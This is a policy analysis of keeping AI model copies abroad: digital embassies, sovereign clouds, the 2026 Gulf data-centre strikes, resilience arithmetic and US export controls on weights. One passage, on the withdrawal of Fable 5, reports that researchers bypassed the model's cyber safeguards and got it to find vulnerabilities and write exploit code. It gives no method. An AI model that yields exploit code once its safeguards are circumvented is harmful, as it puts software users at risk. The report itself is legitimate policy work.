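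These promises seem to deal mainly with chips, which are easier to audit than weights. An inspector can count the accelerators in a data hall and check their serial numbers. That inspection wouldn't reveal whether someone had copied a model, because copying leaves the chips and the original file in place.

Microsoft's arrangement with G42 is older than Stargate UAE. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the investment as part of an effort to lead in AI cloud infrastructure worldwide. American officials were worried about G42's links to China, so the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. CSIS found that Emirati officials accepted the security case for American export controls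 but were frustrated by how the United States applied them. It also found that China was still pressing for technological influence in the region.

The assurances give the American government leverage over both companies. If G42 broke them, the government could refuse it more chips, which would hurt a company that wanted 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than the Microsoft agreement provided for. This gives G42's management a strong reason to keep the assurances, but it has less effect on an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed.

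Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, among others, through its cloud. When it serves a closed model from Emirati data centres, the model's weights must be there too. A customer in Abu Dhabi who uses OpenAI's models through both OpenAI and Microsoft has two suppliers for most commercial purposes, but neither could back up the other if the American government ordered both companies to stop service.

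### G42's digital embassies and the Forum's framework

G42 also wants to host other countries' systems. In January 2026, it announced a framework called Digital Embassies, along with a management system for it called Greenshield. Under Digital Embassies, two governments would agree in advance that the guest state's law governs its data and systems wherever they run. Greenshield would apply the guest state's rules on the machines. It covers who may log in, how data is handled, what is recorded for auditors and how the machines keep running after a failure.

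G42's infrastructure company, Core42, runs Greenshield on its own cloud, which has clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE. G42 also uses Microsoft's cloud services "where appropriate". G42 presents the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible base. It says the campus could serve about half the world's population within 3,200 kilometres, but the combined population of the countries in that area is well under half.

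An agreement of this kind, like Estonia's treaty, binds only the governments that sign it. Its legal protections are therefore less portable than G42 suggests in the announcement, where it compares sovereignty to a flag that travels with a piece of computing work. If Kenya put a model in Core42's European cluster, it would need promises from the host country, from the UAE, which has authority over Core42, and from the United States if Microsoft administered part of the system. Otherwise it would need technical measures that left both companies with nothing useful to hand over.

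G42 called its framework the emerging "de-facto model" for such projects, but in its announcement it did not name any country that had signed up or any AI model that would run under the framework. It also did not explain who would hold the encryption keys or who could shut a system down, so a guest government would have to settle these points in its own contract.

The World Economic Forum published a more detailed guide in May 2026, written with the consultancy Bain & Company. It is meant as a basis for negotiation and binds nobody. The guide organises the subject into five areas in which the guest, the host and any companies involved have to trust one another:

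- *Political commitment.* Both governments need to support the arrangement for many years, so the Forum suggests starting with a trusted ally. The danger is that a new government loses interest.
- *Legal basis and scope.* The agreement should settle immunities, disputes, access, disclosure and commercial use. Gaps in it create loopholes that others can exploit.
- *Data management.* The guest should classify its data and decide which classes may go abroad. The two sides should log every request for access, and an independent body such as a joint commission should review the records.
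- *Technical safeguards.* The guest's systems should run apart from everyone else's, with encryption and a tested plan for moving out. The Forum warns against relying too heavily on one supplier.
- *Operational rules.* Operators should practise switching to the backup, commission outside audits and monitor the system continuously, because "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections."

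Much of this would apply equally well to stored tax records, but a few points are especially useful for AI. The Forum suggests time-limited guarantees that a surge in demand in the host country won't crowd out the guest. Accelerators are scarce, and a host facing the same regional crisis might badly want the ones it has promised to the guest. The Forum also wants guests to be free to use end-to-end encryption with no intermediary holding the keys, which protects a cold replica more than a hot one.

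The advice on moving to another supplier is harder to follow with a closed model, because a ministry can take files it has kept in a common format but can't take a model such as GPT-5.6. The Forum limits its advice to moving data and priority workloads "where feasible". A government that needs to be able to leave its supplier could test an open-weight model on the same tasks and keep it ready, even if it works slightly worse.

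### Sovereign clouds and disconnected systems

In Europe, the usual arrangement is a sovereign cloud region, a commercial cloud site whose provider makes commitments about where it is located, who staffs it and which law applies. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs one called the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it is physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS, and only EU residents operate it. AWS intends to require that staff be EU citizens as well. It owns all of the sovereign cloud through German subsidiaries.

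The separation should help if AWS's systems elsewhere fail or if an American administrator makes a mistake. It's less useful against an American court order, because the parent company still owns the subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives narrower legal protection than S3NS and Bleu, two French clouds with local owners. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Bleu is a joint venture of French companies and uses Microsoft's. An American judge has less power over their French operators than over an AWS subsidiary.

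Even a French operator depends on Google or Microsoft for software updates. It could probably keep an existing system running for a while without updates, but unpatched software becomes steadily less secure. If the cloud offers a closed model, the operator also needs a licence from the developer to run it, and French ownership of the cloud doesn't change the licence's terms.

Customers who want more independence can buy a disconnected system, such as Google Distributed Cloud or Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud. Some installations are "air-gapped", with no connection to the internet. Security-cleared local staff manage them. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the buyers are mostly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and that many installations are secret. They mention systems that the company DNeX runs in Malaysia and AWS's infrastructure for British intelligence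 agencies.

Google has sold its closed Gemini models for use on Google Distributed Cloud since 2025, so a leading American developer's weights can now be in a building that a foreign customer controls. Of these commercial arrangements, this is the best for continuity, because the model can answer requests even if every cable out of the country is broken. It is also the hardest for the developer to accept, because Google can't watch for unusual copying and send someone to investigate as it can in its own data centre. If the model runs in a foreign government building with no outside connection, Google has to rely on the hardware and the customer's guards, even though the customer may be the one who wants to steal or misuse the model.

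A disconnected system can still depend on its supplier for licence renewals, replacement parts or updates carried in on a drive. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some systems are, and warn that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because they rely heavily on American cloud companies. Customers can partly test for this dependence by setting the clock forward a year on a spare machine, keeping it offline and checking whether the model still starts.

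### The arrangements compared

The table brings the answers together. "Probably" marks an inference from how such services normally work.

| Arrangement | Where are the machines? | Whose law applies? | Who operates them? | Who holds the keys to the weights? | Do closed weights leave the developer's country? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference service in the UAE, including the Abu Dhabi system | The UAE; OpenAI's terms don't name the sites | UAE law, and American law over OpenAI | OpenAI's terms don't say | Probably OpenAI; its terms don't say | Almost certainly; its terms don't say so | OpenAI's terms don't say; in practice OpenAI, the site's operator and the UAE |
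| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | UAE law, and American law over the operators | OpenAI and Oracle | The launch announcement doesn't say; probably OpenAI | Yes, once it runs OpenAI's models | The launch announcement doesn't say; in practice the operators and the UAE |
| Microsoft's cloud with G42 | The UAE | UAE law, and American law over Microsoft | Probably Microsoft, with G42 as partner | Probably Microsoft | Yes, for any closed American model it serves from there | Probably Microsoft; also the UAE |
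| G42's Digital Embassies and Greenshield | Core42's sites in North America, Europe and the UAE | The guest's, if the host agrees; other states keep authority over the companies | Core42 | G42's announcement doesn't say | G42's announcement doesn't say | G42's announcement doesn't say |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | The EU | EU and German law, and American law over the parent company | AWS staff who live in the EU | Probably AWS or the model's developer | Yes, for any closed American model it serves from there | AWS, which has promised to fight suspension orders in court |
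| French partner-run clouds (S3NS, Bleu) | France | French and EU law | The French company | Depends on the contract | Yes, for any closed American model they serve | The French company; the American supplier can withhold updates |
| Disconnected systems (Google, Microsoft) | The customer's premises or another secure site | Mainly local law; the supplier remains subject to its own | Cleared local staff | Depends on the contract | Yes, if a foreign customer installs a closed American model | The customer; possibly the supplier, through licences or updates |

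The companies disclose much more about where data goes than about keys and shutdown. This is understandable, because most privacy rules concern data location and companies have security reasons not to publish how they guard their weights. But a supplier could keep a promise that "processing stays in the country" and still be able to turn the system off from California in a minute, so a government shouldn't sign without seeing the details of keys and shutdown in private.

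### How much independence these arrangements give

In a survey for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Meinhardt and colleagues looked at what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell as sovereignty. They concluded that these offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". They credit the companies with letting government records stay in the country and giving some local developers their first access to advanced chips. But the customer still depends on the companies for the technology, and the most viable alternative supplier is usually American too.

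Nvidia promises countries ownership of their AI systems, and by June 2026 it had led or supported the building of "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. A country that owns one can run an open-weight model on it without anyone's permission. But switching to another company's chips later would mean rewriting a lot of software, and buying new Nvidia chips may require an American export licence. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because it needed such a licence.

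Some critics accuse companies of "sovereignty washing", or selling continued dependence as sovereignty. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* (2026), by Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, applies the charge to hosting abroad. Nighat says interest in data embassies grew after drones struck AWS data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and argues that Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are less interested in protecting their own data than in selling protection to others. Saudi Arabia's plans rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, so a guest country would escape its local risks but rely on American chips and software. Nighat points out that even Estonia had help from Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia.

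The Estonian example is weaker than the others because the criticism is much more convincing about services that a supplier can interrupt than about equipment it has already sold. A server that Estonia has bought and installed keeps working if Dell stops supporting it, at least until something breaks, whereas an OpenAI model stops when OpenAI withdraws it. Estonia and Abu Dhabi both depend on a foreign company, but Estonia would have months or years to find a new server supplier, while Abu Dhabi might have no time to find a replacement.

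The companies and the Forum reply that complete independence was never available. The Forum calls self-sufficiency "unrealistic" for most economies because AI infrastructure is expensive and few companies make its parts. It recommends that countries choose which partners to rely on and keep the most important functions at home. OpenAI similarly argues that few countries could build a leading model, so countries should aim for access that suits local needs. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, said at a 2025 event covered by Fortune (2025) that governments could use open-source models for specific purposes where costs are too high. Evtimov called this "probably as sovereign as it will get".

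The reply is right about self-sufficiency. Very few countries could make their own advanced chips or train a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, and Meinhardt and colleagues agree that doing everything alone is practically impossible. But the reply doesn't fully answer the critics, because a government can accept that it will always buy foreign chips and still object to a contract that lets the supplier stop a hospital's AI system overnight. It could ask for a long notice period, a copy that starts without the supplier's key, or an open-weight model on standby. The first two require the developer to give up some control, and the second also makes a stolen copy easier to use. An open-weight model can be run without anyone's cooperation, subject to its licence, which is probably why both Evtimov and Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open models despite their very different interests.

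## Copies abroad as insurance against physical destruction

A fire or a missile can destroy a data centre whatever its owner's contracts promise. The argument for keeping a copy of an AI system abroad as insurance against this has four premises:

1. Some public services will depend on an AI system.
2. One event can destroy all the sites that run it.
3. A distant copy would survive that event.
4. The surviving copy could take over soon enough to matter.

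In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in two Gulf countries. The damage is strong evidence that one event can disable several sites, and fairly good evidence that distant copies survive. It is much less certain that a surviving AI system could take over the work of a disabled one in time.

### How much public services depend on AI

Governments have long depended on ordinary computers. In April 2007, a cyberattack shut down government, bank and media websites in Estonia, which keeps no paper copies of its laws, land registry or other key records, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. The attack is evidence of how much the country relied on its servers, but a copy abroad would have helped little, because the attackers flooded the websites with traffic and didn't destroy any records.

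Few public services rely on an AI model to that degree yet. Abu Dhabi's officials could probably still check permits by hand. But governments are planning to rely on AI more. In June 2026, South Korea's interior ministry began a project to build recovery systems that would keep "AI government" services running without interruption (김, *국가정보자원관리원, 재해복구시스템 구축 본격화…AI 정부 서비스 중단 막는다*, 2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

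Oracle will help to operate Stargate UAE, so Ellison has a product to promote. An agency can also be connected to a model without depending on it. Still, some services will probably come to depend on AI within a few years, as staff lose practice in working without it.

### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room at the Daejeon headquarters of the agency that runs much of South Korea's government computing. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours before firefighters put it out, The Korea Times (2025) reported, and took 647 systems offline, including 436 public services. The government later raised its count to 709, after recovering the system that held its inventory.

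The fire interrupted post office deliveries, mobile identity cards and cremation bookings, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Civil servants lost their email and turned to private messaging apps. After almost a week, the government had restored only 110 of the 647 systems. Asia Business Daily reported that it had all 40 top-priority systems running by the end of October and all 709 systems by 30 December.

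Recovery was slow largely because there were few standby servers to switch to. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that only 28 of the 647 systems had them. The fire completely destroyed 96 systems, none of which had a standby. For another 19 systems, the government had arranged to copy the data but had no servers to run it on. A standby server, like a hot replica of a model, can take over at once, whereas copied data, like a cold replica, has to wait until someone finds machines to run it. State auditors later blamed some of the damage on weak backup and recovery arrangements and on illegal electrical work by an unregistered contractor, according to 김's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (2026).

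Some files had no backup. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reported that the government's internal cloud storage, G-Drive, lost 858 terabytes of officials' work. An official explained that G-Drive was large, slow storage and that the government had not backed it up as it did other systems. Model weights are much smaller, so 858 terabytes would hold 550 copies of Kimi K3.

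None of this required a copy abroad. South Korea rebuilt some of the systems at its centre in Daegu, another South Korean city, and a standby site there would have survived the fire. A government that mainly worries about fires, floods and careless contractors can usually keep its second copy elsewhere in its own country, which avoids the legal problems of a foreign host. The argument for a copy abroad depends on the risk of war, or of a disaster big enough to affect the whole country.

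### What Estonia and Ukraine moved abroad

Small countries have the best reason to keep copies abroad. Taimar Peterkop, then head of Estonia's information system authority, told Microsoft that Estonia backed up its most sensitive data at home but was too small to keep everything there. At first, diplomats carried hard drives of critical data to Estonian embassies (Allan 2026, *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*). Estonia and Microsoft then ran a pilot project in which they copied the official legal gazette and the president's website to a commercial cloud, and tested moving services to the backup (failover) and back again (failback).

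Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg came next. e-Estonia, the government's showcase for its digital services, says the site holds backups and can also run the most critical services, but doesn't say which services those are. The first ten databases Estonia chose for it included the population, land and business registers, the treasury's information system and court files. Ordinary servers can run all of these. Estonia has never had to govern from Luxembourg, so the data embassy has not been tested in an emergency.

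Ukraine had to test this idea during a war. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data out of public clouds. Parliament changed the law about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and ministries began copying their data to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland to speed up the transfer. One of Russia's early missile strikes targeted a government data centre, but the state kept its main digital services running. By the end of the year, Amazon alone had helped move more than 10 petabytes from ministries, universities and companies, equal in size to over 6,000 copies of Kimi K3.

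*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that copies outside the country make a state more resilient, citing Ukraine's expansion of its digital public services under Russian attack. This seems right for registers and websites, but Ukraine was moving software that runs on ordinary servers, and European data centres had plenty of those. Ukraine also had some warning. If Russia had attacked two weeks earlier, officials would have had to choose between obeying the law and saving the data.

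### Why losing two zones defeated the usual backup plan

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones. Pakistan Today (2026) reports that AWS defines a zone as one or more connected data centres, isolated from the region's other zones. The zones are far enough apart that a fire in one shouldn't reach another, but they are within about 100 kilometres of each other. Data can therefore travel between them in a millisecond or two, which lets customers keep nearly identical copies in several zones. The usual backup plan is to run a service in two or three zones and assume that no more than one will fail at a time.

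AWS's UAE region had three zones. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, something struck a data centre in one of them and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A second zone failed soon after. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Water from the firefighting also damaged some of the equipment.

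Losing two zones out of three is much worse than losing one. Many databases keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only when at least two copies have recorded it, to keep the copies consistent. If two zones fail, the third can't form a majority and has to stop accepting changes, even if it is undamaged. The remaining zone may also lack capacity. If each zone normally does a third of the work, losing one means each of the others has to do 1.5 times its normal work, but losing two means the last has to do three times its normal work, and few customers pay to keep that much capacity idle. The third UAE zone kept operating normally. But AWS said that some services there suffered because they depended on the damaged zones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*.

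Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem reported serious problems, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. AWS advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, but Christian notes that customers are responsible for making those backups. The law also required many banks, healthcare providers and government agencies to keep their data in the country, so they could not legally restore their services elsewhere. The UAE's central bank soon gave banks short-term permission to use foreign data centres, as Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported on 10 March. Such permission comes too late for a bank that has no backup abroad and whose data centre at home is already damaged.

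AWS first expected to reconnect the damaged UAE zone within several hours, but once the damage had spread, it expected recovery to take at least a day. By 30 April it expected recovery to take several months and still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Drone activity caused a second disruption in Bahrain in late March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). The loss of another zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline.

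On 15 September, AWS announced that some of the losses were permanent. It could not recover data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one zone in the UAE (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in CircleID, *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*).

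AWS also said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. This supports the premise that distant copies survive, although AWS has an interest in saying so and hasn't disclosed how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

A model's weights would have been easier to keep running than a database, because they don't change between releases. The copies don't need to be constantly synchronized, so a single intact one can go on answering questions. But a ministry's AI service also needs logins, case files and a record of decisions, which are kept in ordinary databases.

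### When the host is the target

A customer with one copy in Bahrain and another in the ruined UAE zone would have lost both, even though the countries are several hundred kilometres apart. Both countries host American forces and were within range of Iranian drones. Storing copies in two countries is therefore not much safer than storing both in one if the same war can damage both sites.

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati data centres deliberately, and calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Its commentary suggests that Iran may have wanted to make America's Gulf allies suffer for the war, or to damage computing that American and Israeli forces might be using. It may also have wanted to disrupt everyday life. After the attacks, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure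 of American technology companies.

Distant sites can therefore also be in danger together if they share an owner. RUSI notes that AWS's advice to move to other regions favours large international clouds over purely national ones, but a government that relies on an American cloud company for its resilience may be relying on a company that is itself a target.

AI campuses are in danger too. On 3 April, an Iranian general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed satellite imagery of the site, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Zolfaghari said Iran would attack if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The article cites a count of 29 technology facilities on Iran's target list, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

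Stargate UAE is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has already targeted, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report's unnamed sources say Emirati officials are now likely to split the planned 5-gigawatt campus into a network of data centres across the country. The officials are also considering air defences, and underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

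Dispersal and thick concrete should make it harder for one attack to destroy everything in the UAE. They help less in a long war, when the attacker can strike again, as the repeated disruptions in Bahrain suggest. G42 has suggested that the campus could host other countries' systems. An African or Asian government that accepted the offer would protect its systems against disasters at home but expose them to a conflict in which it has no part.

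### How much each extra site helps

A simple formula separates the risks of individual sites from the risks they share. Suppose a model runs at n sites. Each has its own yearly probability of destruction, q₁ to qₙ, from causes such as fires that have nothing to do with the other sites. There is also a yearly probability c of a common event that destroys all of them. The probability of losing every site in a given year is then:

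c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The first term is the chance of the common event. The second is the chance that it doesn't happen but every site fails anyway.

Suppose that q is 1% for every site and c is 0.5%. A single site has a yearly risk of 0.5% + 99.5% × 1%, or about 1.5%. A second site nearby reduces this to 0.51%, but a third site hardly changes it, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the common event. The last two rows of the table assume that moving the second site far away reduces c to 0.05%.

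| Sites | Common risk (c) | Chance of losing all in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.5% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Two nearby sites | 0.5% | 0.51% | 5.0% |
| Three nearby sites | 0.5% | 0.50% | 4.9% |
| Two distant sites | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Two distant sites, the foreign one with a 5% risk of its own | 0.05% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

In the bottom row, a foreign site that is five times as likely to be destroyed as a second site at home still gives better protection, provided the dangers it faces are unrelated to those at home. A government therefore needs a host country that is unlikely to be in danger at the same time as its own, even if that country isn't the safest in the world. Judging this means looking at alliances and military bases as well as distance. The government might also choose a different cloud company for the foreign site, since an enemy may attack one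 company's buildings in several countries.

The formula is crude. It assumes the common event destroys every site or none, whereas the Gulf strikes destroyed some and spared others. Nobody knows the true value of c, and it can rise sharply within days when a war starts. The term c also covers dangers that distance does not reduce, such as an intruder who obtains an administrator's password and deletes every online copy. A cold copy on a disconnected drive protects against that better than another hot replica does.

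### Saving the model without saving the service

The table's figures show whether a copy survives, not whether anyone can use it. Sending Kimi K3 abroad takes minutes, but running it takes at least 16 accelerators, and preferably 64, along with power, cooling, tested software and staff, which are hard to find at short notice. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, said after AWS's September announcement that people don't realise how scarce inference capacity is (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). He was arguing that Amazon should keep building, but scarcity would also matter after a regional war, when every displaced customer would be trying to rent the same chips.

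Most models are in little danger of being lost. If a missile strike destroyed every accelerator in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would still have GPT-5.6 in the United States, and anyone could download Kimi K3 again. The exception is a model that a government has further trained and keeps in only one place. Storing a cold copy abroad, one that isn't running on any hardware, would protect that model and cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't keep the model available to the ministry that uses it immediately after an attack.

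Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argues that a data embassy should be a live "digital twin" of the home systems, with automatic rerouting when they fail, rather than a passive backup. Davison (2026) reports in *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk* that Gartner expects at least 15% of countries in unstable regions to have data embassy agreements by 2029. In the data embassies Davison describes, only the home country holds the decryption keys, so it should keep a spare set where an attack on the home systems can't reach them.

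South Korea is also moving towards live backups, though within its own borders. It plans to have recovery systems for 97 important systems by 2028 and to close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (한, 2026). The most important systems should be back within an hour of a disaster, according to *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026). For 2026, parliament approved 343.4 billion won, roughly $240 million, for recovery systems and the gradual move out of Daejeon.

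Next to that budget, a small hot replica is affordable. Assuming an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, though prices vary a lot, 16 of them cost about $420,000 a year and 64 cost about $1.7 million. Staff and networking would add to this. The objection is therefore weak against a modest emergency service, but much stronger against a plan to duplicate everything a government does with AI. Larger reserves would have to do other work in normal times to justify their cost, and the guest would then depend on the host to hand them over in a crisis.

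Even with chips in place, a hot replica is useful only if users at home can reach it, which may be difficult if the same attack has cut cables or power. It also needs up-to-date copies of the records it works on, and the law has to allow those records to leave the country.

How much of this protection is worth paying for depends on how long a service can be down. An office that checks building permits could probably go a month without its model, so a cold copy and a contract to rent chips should be enough. A system that helps dispatch ambulances needs either a hot replica or dispatchers who still practise working without AI, which may well be cheaper.

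## Copies abroad as insurance against being cut off by another government

A developer's government can also take a model offline by ordering the developer to stop serving it, even if every machine that runs it is intact. In June 2026, the American government barred all foreigners from using two of the world's best models, and their developer, Anthropic, ended up switching them off for Americans too. The outage lasted less than three weeks, but it is the best evidence so far of how such an order works and which kinds of copy would survive one.

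### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who look for and fix weaknesses in software.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Formally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to a foreign person, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).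 Anthropic had no licence and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the department lifted them for both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

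The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

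Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already-known vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The published evidence favours Anthropic's account, but most of it comes from the company itself.

Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Foreign customers had no part in these disputes and could neither predict the order nor end it.

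*Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), recounts the French president's warning that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. An article in Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, that the city of Rio de Janeiro published an open model a day later, and that Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". The article treats all three as responses to American policy, but only the marketing could have been, since a leading model can't be trained in a day or two.

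The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off a model, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage this does. Fable had been out for three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and its users could go back to Opus 4.8. Woodward and Rogoyski still mention businesses whose work stopped mid-task, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies were especially exposed if their software automatically adopted the newest model. An order covering every model from a developer, after years of use in hospitals and tax offices, would be far more serious.

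### When copying a model counts as an export

American export law covers sending an item out of the United States (an export), sending it from one foreign country to another (a re-export), and giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

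Most exports don't need a licence. An exporter needs one if the item is on a control list for its destination, or if the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells the company that a licence is required. BIS can do this in an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

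The legal basis for the June letter was weak. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model remotely is an export, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

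Commerce could argue that giving someone access to the model amounts to handing over the technology, because a user who asks enough questions can train an imitation on the answers. But according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules still don't count giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

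Rozenshtein calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A government that asks for a copy of a model instead of remote access is therefore asking for something that BIS has a much clearer right to control.

| What someone does with a model | Is it an export under American law? |
|---|---|
| Sends unencrypted closed weights from the United States to a server abroad | Yes, even if the developer owns the server |
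| Moves American weights from one foreign country to another | Yes, as a re-export |
| Hands them to a new user in the same foreign country | It counts as an in-country transfer |
| Lets a foreign employee in the United States copy the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Stores end-to-end encrypted weights abroad | No, if the encryption meets set standards and the site isn't in Russia or an arms-embargoed country |
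| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | No, since published technology is outside the rules |
| Answers prompts from users abroad | Traditionally no, but Commerce treated it as one in June 2026 |

The exception for encrypted files dates from 2016 and suits a cold replica. An American developer could probably keep an encrypted backup in a vault in Luxembourg without it counting as an export, as long as no third party has the keys. Giving someone the keys can require the same licence as sending the weights, so the exception doesn't help with a hot replica.

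The licence rules for weights have changed twice since the start of 2025. That January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that many.

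The rule exempted open weights and let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send closed weights anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But it also covered some weights that companies abroad had trained on chips made with American technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that this gave countries outside the favoured allies a reason to publish their models, since published weights were exempt.

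In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Some lawyers describe the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown was still calling BIS's position a non-enforcement policy in June 2026. Either way, BIS doesn't seem to be enforcing any general licence requirement for closed weights, so a company can probably send them to a friendly country until BIS tells it by letter to stop.

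BIS's latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. Because the rule controls what a data centre does with its chips, BIS doesn't have to show that remote use is an export.

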